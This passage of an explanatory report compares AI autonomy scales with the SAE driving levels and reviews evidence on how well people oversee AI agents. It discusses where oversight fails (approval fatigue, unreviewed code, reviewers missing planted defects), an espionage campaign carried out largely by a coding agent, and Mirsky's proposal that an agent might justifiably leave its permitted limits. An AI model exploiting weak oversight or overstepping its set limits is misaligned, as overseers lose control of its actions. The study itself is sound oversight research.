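- **Superhuman:** better than everybody.

Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a "superhuman" narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as only an "emerging" general one. They called these ratings approximate because no benchmark was broad enough to settle them.

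The autonomy scale is the part that resembles J3016.

| Autonomy level | Role of the AI | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1 | Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising documents |
| 3 | Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and agree on goals | Training against a chess program |
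| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Advancing research on protein folding |
| 5 | Agent | The AI works on its own | An autonomous personal assistant |

Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without obliging anyone to use them. In their example, even if Level 5 cars were everywhere, people might want to drive a Level 0 car to teach a learner, take a driving test, enjoy themselves, or cope with weather in which the sensors could not be trusted. Similarly, a company with a very capable model might let it answer questions about the accounts but not pay suppliers, because making payments carries more risk.

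Separate scales for performance and autonomy are an improvement on a single scale. A reader of OpenAI's levels could easily assume that a more capable system must also be more autonomous. With two scales, a laboratory can report better performance while deliberately keeping autonomy low, and readers need not see that as falling behind.

The "unlocking" half of the argument is weaker. Morris and colleagues associate full autonomy with general systems at the virtuoso level or above, but people can give a weak system full autonomy too. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists were already running AutoGPT, a program that let a language model set its own sub-goals and act on them in a loop, and it often got stuck. Morris and colleagues surely meant that capability is necessary for autonomy to go *well*, but even that has exceptions. A narrow enough domain can make up for a lack of ability, as it does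 for London's driverless trains, and the autonomy scale does not record a system's domain.

The framework also differs from J3016 in what counts as evidence. Morris and colleagues want to rate a system by what it can be shown to do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Anyone with a good test can therefore challenge a performance level, unlike an SAE level, which the maker assigns. The autonomy level depends on how a particular person or company is using the system, so the same chatbot could be a tool at one time and a consultant later the same day.

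### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, borrowed its levels from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI wanted to know how close AI systems were to doing AI research themselves, and thought the usual evidence, such as benchmark scores and computing power, was too indirect. Its paper *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) therefore listed the tasks that make up AI research. The list was modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task, but too broadly to be much use to an AI laboratory.

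The list has over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments and systems, analysing, and communicating. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

| Rating | Name | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional help, such as looking something up | The work, in the same way as before |
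| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI called its ratings "quite subjective" and hoped somebody would develop them into a number that people could track over time. Anthropic did so in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which presented the R&D Automation Index as a prototype and wrote the levels as AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* says that a system at AL5 would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test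 a solution, and deploy it without a person.

To calculate the index, Anthropic used internal documents, including Slack messages, as a record of what its staff and AI systems were doing. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that the researchers drew a 20% sample every week in July 2026, and that a Claude-based agent sorted 15,000 tasks. Claude models also made the ratings.

The share of work at AL4, where Claude "leads", rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so between 64% and 74% was at AL3, where a person still directs the AI closely. These figures suggest a smaller role for Claude than an earlier figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which put Claude's share of the company's newly merged code at over 80%. Claude could write most of the code and still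 lead only about a quarter of the work, because somebody has to decide which code to write and whether the result is any good.

The rise to 26% may make the change look more sudden than it was, since the index counts only tasks that reach a threshold. For example, if AL4 meant doing at least 75% of a task, Claude's contribution in February might range evenly from 35% to just under 75% across all tasks, so it would lead none of them. If its contribution to every task then grew by ten percentage points by August, a quarter of the tasks would pass the threshold. The index would rise from 0 to 25%, while Claude's average contribution would rise only from 55% to 65%. The change would still matter to the people doing those tasks, who would now supervise the AI instead of directing it closely. But the rise in the index would not by itself justify expecting 50% six months later.

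Staff might also move on to new kinds of work as Claude takes over the old ones, and an index based on the old list of tasks would then overstate how much of the job had gone to AI. TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic compared its sample with a set of tasks from January 2026 and found no increase in wholly new tasks done by people. Epoch AI mentions the opposite problem, that automated research may come to look quite unlike human research. For example, AI systems might never need to write each other memos, and a list based on human habits would miss whatever they did instead.

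The most obvious weakness is that Anthropic uses Claude to rate Claude's work. The ratings are based on written records, so if a researcher explains the crucial idea over lunch and then types a one-line request, the records will show an AI completing a task from a high-level prompt. The records could also understate the AI's role if people tidy up the agent's work and post it as their own. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the proposal, says outside verification would require a method shared between companies and a check on the rating model by a third party or by another company's model.

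METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to a large amount of unpublished data. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, which had several plausible explanations.

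METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That threshold is part of the company's safety policy and is separate from the index. Still, if evaluators with this much access cannot be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, an exact-looking figure of 26% deserves some caution.

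OpenAI also uses Epoch AI's list. When it sorted its coding agents' output into the six categories, high-level planning was still a minimal part. But OpenAI measured the text its agents produced and did not publish ratings from 0 to 5, so the two companies' results are not directly comparable.

### The three scales and J3016

| | J3016 | OpenAI's five levels | *Levels of AGI* | R&D Automation Index |
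|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is ranked | The roles of person and system | Capability, mixed with type of product | Performance and autonomy, on separate scales | The role of AI in each task, added up as a share of work |
| Who assigns the level | The maker, by design intent | OpenAI | Nobody in particular; performance is open to testing | Anthropic, using Claude |
| Operating limits | Stated separately, as the domain | None | Narrow or general, but no domain | AI research and development at Anthropic |
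| Who handles failure | Driver, fallback-ready user or system | Not stated | Implied by the role, not assigned | A person up to AL4; nobody named at AL5 |
| Rank claimed | Officially no, though the levels are cumulative | Yes, as stages of progress | Yes for performance; higher autonomy is not always better | Yes, by degree of automation |
| Date attached | No | No; the separate research goals have dates | No | Dated measurements, no target |
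| Stated link to the driving levels | — | None known | Yes | None |

The SAE and AI scales differ most in the row on failure. The SAE committee built its levels around who brings the car to safety, and none of the AI scales gives that question the same importance. Epoch's rubric comes closest, because at AL4 a person corrects and approves the work.

For the same reason, the numbers do not mean what they mean for cars. A person may sleep while a Level 4 feature drives, but a person whose AI works at AL4 has to supervise it. That is closer to the job of a Level 2 driver, although a researcher, unlike a driver, can often check finished work before using it. A reader who knows the car levels and sees that Claude has reached "level 4" for a quarter of Anthropic's research could easily conclude that nobody is supervising that quarter.

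The same name can also mean different things on different scales. "Agent" is the third of OpenAI's five levels but the highest of Google DeepMind's autonomy levels. Morris and colleagues call Level 3 a "collaborator" that works with the person as an equal, while Epoch AI's Level 3 "collaborates" under close direction.

Of the three scales, only *Levels of AGI* is documented as drawing on the driving levels. Epoch's rubric resembles J3016 more than OpenAI's scale does, with six levels running from no automation to no human involvement. But Epoch AI credits O\*NET for the task list and gives no source for the ratings. The resemblance alone is weak evidence of borrowing, because Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation for undersea robots in 1978, decades before J3016. Numbered scales can also come from other fields. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels loosely follow the biosafety levels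 of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

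## Autonomy scales that researchers have proposed for AI agents

The scales that AI laboratories use mainly track progress. Researchers have proposed others that are closer in aim to J3016, because they describe how a person and an AI agent divide the work. Two of these start from the SAE driving levels, but the idea of grading automation is much older than J3016.

### The ten levels of 1978

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank wrote their scale for underwater robots that people controlled remotely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a risk-scoring method for organisations that use AI agents, traces graded automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

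At Level 1, the person does everything. At Level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at Level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at Level 4 it recommends one. At Level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at Level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. From Level 7 up, it acts without asking, and Levels 7 to 9 differ in how much it tells the person afterwards. At Level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

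The difference between Levels 5 and 6 shows only when the person doesn't respond. If the operator steps away, a Level 5 robot waits for them to return, while a Level 6 robot goes ahead and finishes the task. J3016 treats the same problem as a matter of fallback, which separates its Level 3 from its Level 4. Several of the newer agent scales don't cover what happens when the person doesn't respond.

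In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens argued for rating automation separately at each of four stages of a task, instead of on one scale. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A coding agent that reads a whole codebase unprompted but waits for permission to change a line could then rate high for gathering information and low for action. The three researchers were more cautious about automating decisions than about automating the first two stages, at least where a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

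### One request at five levels

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. They name each level after the role left to the user. To show that only this role changes, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The request is to help the user find out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

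| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports the user has opened, and completes code as the user analyses data | The user plans the work, and the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
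| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the research, and asks which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable | The user can comment, request changes or pause the agent, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Chooses the sources, datasets and report format, and asks only for log-ins, access keys and final confirmation | The user approves or refuses, and can list beforehand which actions need approval |
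| 5 | Observer | Produces a finished report with code and figures, and works around any obstacles | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch |

Level 3 and Level 4 agents both stop for the user's input when they are about to write the report. A Level 3 agent asks what the user wants from it, so the user acts as a consultant and shapes the result. A Level 4 agent has already settled on a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to approve that choice, which the user will usually do.

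These numbers do not match the driving levels. The user of a Level 3 car must be able to take over, whereas an agent's user may lose that ability at Level 3.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple task. They also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which they tie to the agent's tools. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

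This lets a developer improve a model without removing the checks on it, as do the separate scales in *Levels of AGI*. But it also resembles J3016's reliance on design intent, which let carmakers choose the level with the fewest duties.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* to hold developers accountable. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer would be a third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit like METR, or a company.

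1. The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The model for this is the safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a particular setting.
2. The issuer runs its own private tests to check the argument.
3. If the agent passes, the issuer grants the certificate, which stays with the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents can read it. If it fails, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.
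4. When the developer changes the agent or its environment, the certificate lapses until the issuer has reviewed the new version. A minor change could get a quicker review.

In principle, the certificate corrects two faults in how the levels are applied to cars. Someone other than the maker confirms the level, and the certificate ties it to stated operating conditions, as the SAE committee wanted with its usage specification.

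Feng and colleagues suggest determining an agent's level of autonomy with an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, it tries again with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also offers advice, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

An agent might succeed at 60% of tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 90% with advice. The same agent would be Level 5 with a threshold of 50%, Level 4 with 70% and Level 3 with 85%. The test mostly measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on its capability, and the definition was meant to leave capability out. The test also gives little information about the most autonomy an agent can be given, because a customer can still leave an agent alone even if it fails that way and isn't rated Level 5.

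Another difficulty is that Feng and colleagues define a user as the person or AI agent that made the request. An agent with a Level 4 certificate might therefore get all its approvals from a second program, with no person involved, whereas a buyer who reads "approver" will probably assume it means a person.

Developers change prompts and tools often, so certificate issuers would be under pressure to treat most changes as minor. If issuers were companies competing for developers' fees, they would also have a reason to be lenient. Feng and colleagues compare their proposal to the certificates that Cloudflare, an internet company, provides for websites that meet basic requirements. Those requirements are fairly easy to check, but it takes judgement to decide whether an agent asks for approval whenever an action is "consequential".

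They also give an example in which the level is a poor guide to risk. Some AI companies' safety policies treat the ability to earn money independently as a warning sign. A Level 4 agent that needs only one click of approval to do so carries similar risks to a Level 5 agent that needs none, even though the Level 5 agent may look more dangerous.

### Four numbers instead of one

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels into an autonomy scale from A.0 to A.5 and adds scales for efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much an agent can change in its environment and how much that environment matters. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to goals the agent sets for itself, and generality from one task to everything a human mind can do.

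"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" rates Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, with access to tools such as a web browser. The model gets a 3 for autonomy because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. It also gets a 3 for efficacy, since it acts mostly through the people who read its answers but can operate some software directly. Its goal complexity is 4 because it can split a goal into parts and coordinate them, and its generality is 3 because it works in several unrelated fields.

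| Agent | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, has the same autonomy rating as Claude. A regulator who looked only at that rating would treat them alike, although AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go.

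The efficacy rating comes from a grid that combines how much the agent can change with whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly on the physical world. A small effect on the physical world scores 3, the same as a substantial effect through people. The rating can therefore change while the model stays the same. If a laboratory connected Claude to equipment that let it make substantial, lasting physical changes, its efficacy would rise to 4, and its autonomy could remain at 3. Like a car's operational design domain, the rating takes account of the kind of environment, but it doesn't specify the environment's exact limits.

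The autonomy scale follows J3016 less closely than it appears to. At A.4, an agent does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and a person keeps oversight for when those circumstances no longer hold. In a car, relying on a person at that point would suggest Level 3 rather than Level 4. The ratings are also open to dispute. AlphaGo is rated A.3, but people only start and stop its games and deal with technical problems, so A.4 seems to fit at least as well.

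*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) also extends the driving levels to AI agents but keeps the handover to a human at Level 3. Its example for that level is a surgical robot that stitches a wound alone and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. Its Level 4 example is a warehouse robot that runs continuously inside a fenced site, where supervisors can override it.

Mirsky mainly asks whether an agent should ever refuse an instruction, as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner in front of a car. At Level 4, an agent might even break its own limits. For example, the warehouse robot might leave its fenced site to carry explosives away from a fire. SAE levels depend on the system staying within its domain, so a scale that allows justified exceptions would make the stated limits less dependable.

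### Should anyone build the top level?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, think developers should stop short of the highest level. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their scale depends on how much of a program's course the model controls:

- **Simple processor:** the model produces text, which has no effect on what the program does next.
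- **Router:** the model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
- **Tool call:** the model chooses a tool and what to feed into it.
- **Multi-step agent:** the model decides which step to take next and whether to continue.
- **Fully autonomous agent:** the model writes new code and runs it.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" considers how giving a model more control affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, including how much the model can help a user, but so do the risks to privacy, safety and security, and actions that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. At the fifth, the agent writes its own code and could create a way to reach them that nobody foresaw.

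"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. The paper concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that agents under partial human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

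The argument relies on reasoning, published research and product marketing, not on measured rates of harm. A later case partly supports it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage against about 30 targets. According to Liu and colleagues, the agent carried out 80 to 90% of the attack by itself, which fits the claim that risk grows with autonomy. But people were still directing the agent, so a ban that applied only to fully autonomous agents would not have covered it.

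The danger of an autonomous agent arguably depends on what it can reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable, but make an exception for an agent that has limited capabilities, is reliably aligned with people's intentions, and has wholly contained effects. Feng and colleagues think a fully autonomous agent may be justified in a sealed simulation, or where the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse. A code-writing agent with no connection to the outside world could well do less damage than one that only picks from a list of tools, if those tools include access to a company's bank account.

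Mitchell and colleagues can answer this because they define a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code *beyond predefined constraints*, which excludes an agent inside a sealed simulation. This makes their position easier to defend but narrower, and the disagreement is then about whether the constraints will hold. However, their own scale omits this condition, so its top level includes any model that creates and runs new code, which ordinary coding agents do every day.

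*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) interprets the objection to full autonomy as an objection to agents that set or change their own objectives. It replies that an agent caught between two values needs only enough freedom to adjust its objectives within limits, but concedes that the line between this limited freedom and full autonomy may be very fine.

### A coding agent that asks before some commands

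A coding agent might read files, edit them and run tests without asking, but ask before it installs a package, deletes a folder or sends code to a shared repository. The user can see what it is doing, type a correction at any time, and edit files by hand.

The table classifies this agent on five scales. One of them, from the intergovernmental OECD, has four degrees of "action autonomy", which Lassiter and Bent describe in their survey of agent definitions.

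| Scale | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5 for some commands, Level 7 for the rest | It waits for approval of some commands, and runs the others and then shows the result |
| OECD | Low for some commands, medium for the rest | It needs a yes for some, and runs the others unless the user stops it |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | It works alone and stops for approval of consequential actions |
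| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | It does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous, or multi-step if the permission rules count as constraints | It writes and runs new code |

The first two scales can apply to each action separately, so different parts of the session fall at different levels. They also cover what happens when the user says nothing, which the other three don't.

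An agent labeled Level 4 on the scale from Feng and colleagues can work at several levels in one afternoon. A coding agent is at Level 1 while it completes a line the user is typing, and at Level 2 while the two of them work on different parts of the same bug. It is at Level 3 when it asks which of two libraries the user prefers, and at Level 4 when it requests permission to install the chosen one. If the user then turns off permission requests and leaves the agent to work alone, it is at Level 5.

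That last setting, with every request turned off and nobody watching, is strictly below Level 5, though it seems to belong there. The definition depends on which controls exist and not on whether anyone is using them. At Level 5 the user's only means of involvement is the off switch, but this user could still type a correction on returning.

The SAE committee dealt with a similar problem by classifying features instead of cars, and only while the features are engaged. The agent can be classified the same way if each permission setting counts as a separate feature. Under the committee's rule, a setting that relies on the user even occasionally gets the lower level. With permission requests on, the agent would be Level 4 even if it asked about only one command in 200, or Level 3 if it ever needed the user's preferences to continue. With requests off, Level 5 describes it best in practice.

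The level still doesn't specify which commands require permission, which is what a user most needs to know. Two agents could both be Level 4 even if one asks before opening any file outside the project and the other asks only before spending money.

### The levels in use

Liu and colleagues, at the Responsible AI Institute, built the five user roles into their ARC framework in July 2026. An organisation picks the level that best fits its agent and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve kinds of risk, such as how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can undo its actions. A score of 3 on any of the twelve, or a rating of Level 5, puts the agent in the high-risk tier, whatever its average score. Levels 3 and 4 affect the tier only in borderline cases, where they raise a low-risk agent to medium.

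Autonomy therefore often has little influence on the result. In one of the framework's examples, a system that only advises people is at Level 1 or 2 but counts as high risk because it handles regulated data. This sensibly avoids treating the level as a measure of danger.

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk rather than autonomy, and Liu and colleagues argue that it does not properly consider agents because it predates their spread. They add that American guidance on the models banks use explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

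Product names don't reliably indicate an agent's level. As of June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at Level 1 and GitHub's Copilot Agent at Level 3, where the user has a quite different role. They placed OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, although "operator" is their name for the user at Level 1.

ARC leaves the scoring to the organisation, which can make the same convenient choices that J3016 allows. A score can easily come out too low, even in ARC's own examples. The framework gives 3 for "action authority" to any agent that can execute transactions in full, but its example transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, scores 1 on that measure and ends up in the medium tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective.

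An organisation could also add one approval request to a Level 5 agent and call it Level 4. If no risk then scored 3, the agent would leave the high-risk tier, even if the approver did not read the request.

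## How well people supervise AI agents, compared with drivers

Approval requests are a safeguard only if people read them. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that people who oversee AI agents often miss dangerous or faulty work, and may miss more after an agent has performed well for a while. Drivers who supervise reliable automated cars behave similarly. An agent's supervisor usually has more time than a driver and can undo more of the damage, but often finds it harder to tell when something is wrong.

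### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless users changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

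Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, so they may not simply be growing complacent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic infers that people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

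Approving more of an agent's actions automatically doesn't necessarily make oversight worse, because approving each step is only one way to supervise, and often a poor one. A developer who approves 100 file edits one by one may never look at the finished program. Another who lets the agent make all 100, then runs the tests and reads the combined changes, may well find more mistakes, since some appear only when the edited code runs as a whole. The second method is safe only if the agent does nothing irreversible along the way.

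The interruption figures are weaker evidence that users watch carefully than they first seem. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they correct the agent in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also give it harder tasks, which need more input. Interruption counts also exclude the mistakes that users failed to notice.

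Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test that directly measured how often people miss an agent's mistakes. In the test, 1,053 paid testers used the agent for coding work, and partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

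The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by being careless. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had a reason to want the human figure to look poor. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though, because most testers missed the command even when fresh.

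Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. This gap suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a stream of small ones. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, though, because most commands are harmless, and people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

### A company that doubled its output

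In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output in merged *pull requests*, proposed changes to a shared codebase that a colleague normally reviews before the team accepts them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

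He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. The estimates are based on the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. These developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate attributes only part of this increase to AI, a 1.46-fold rise in output. It is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

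| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review rose more than the percentage did, because the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as before. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Of every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many as before. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more substantive reviewing in total, but far too little to keep up with the growth in pull requests.

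The merge rate is a poor measure of code quality, because a team that reviews more leniently will also merge more. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, is more informative, and it declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but teams revert only the faults they notice. The revert rate also doesn't capture outages or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

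Perhaps automated reviewers caught the defects that people used to catch, or human review had never caught many serious defects, or the defects had yet to surface. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Developers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code, since among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. Reviewers seem to have had more code than they could keep up with.

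The company encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending, so it may not be typical. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human code. Both findings can be true if reviewers skip many AI-written changes and take longer over the rest.

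### Experiments with planted and natural errors

Laboratory experiments can measure what reviewers miss, because the researchers know the right answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

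Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Skill in Python helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

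In two other tasks, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure like this, participants caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. This resembles the driving experiment by Fu and colleagues, in which supervisors relaxed as the car kept stopping correctly, but here a single correct task seems to have been enough. The result is fragile because only six people were in the second group, and participants caught almost the same share of hidden defects before the visible failure as after it (39% and 40%).

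Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made while using a web browser. They tested it on 12 people, too few for precise estimates. They reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large. With the new interface, participants found errors faster (−0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18), and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error (0.85). In the team's earlier tests, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

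*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports something similar among physicians. When a language model gave them a biased answer, they seldom improved their diagnosis on their second attempt, and reading the model's reasoning didn't help. The confidence intervals are so wide that the size of the effect is unknown.

The largest of the medical experiments with a language model is more encouraging on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

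However, the sources could mislead physicians. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did. This doesn't prove that the sources changed their minds, because physicians who found the model's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously.

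Chanda and colleagues' published counts also imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians with the model's help did better than physicians alone but worse than the model alone. These were multiple-choice questions from public collections, and the model may have seen some of them in training, so the ranking might not hold in a clinic.

Experience only partly protects people from following an AI system's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

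*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI agents and claims that overseeing them erodes the skills that oversight needs. This is worrying because, in the Python experiment, programming skill helped people catch defects and practice with agents did not. But none of these experiments followed people long enough to show their skills declining.

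### More time, and more that can be undone

A supervising driver may have only a second or two to react, but a developer can usually wait an hour or more to review an agent's work without anything getting worse. Reaction time hardly matters when the agent has finished or is waiting, and the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long monitoring, should matter less too.

The extra time helps only people who use it. Participants in the Python experiment could spend as long as they liked on each task, but many handed in faulty code after a few minutes. Supervisors also lose the extra time if the agent acts without waiting, because a command that deletes a folder, for example, takes effect before anyone can read it.

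Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The company used Claude to classify the actions and could not always tell real actions from tests.

Even a small share of irreversible actions can affect many jobs. If an agent takes 200 actions to finish a job and each has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, it will take at least one irreversible action in about 80% of jobs. Such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true figure would be lower. Most irreversible actions would be trivial, but an agent can also send money, publish private data or operate equipment. Some of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to involve moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory. A reversible mistake can also do lasting harm if nobody finds it before others rely on it.

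### Errors that look like finished work

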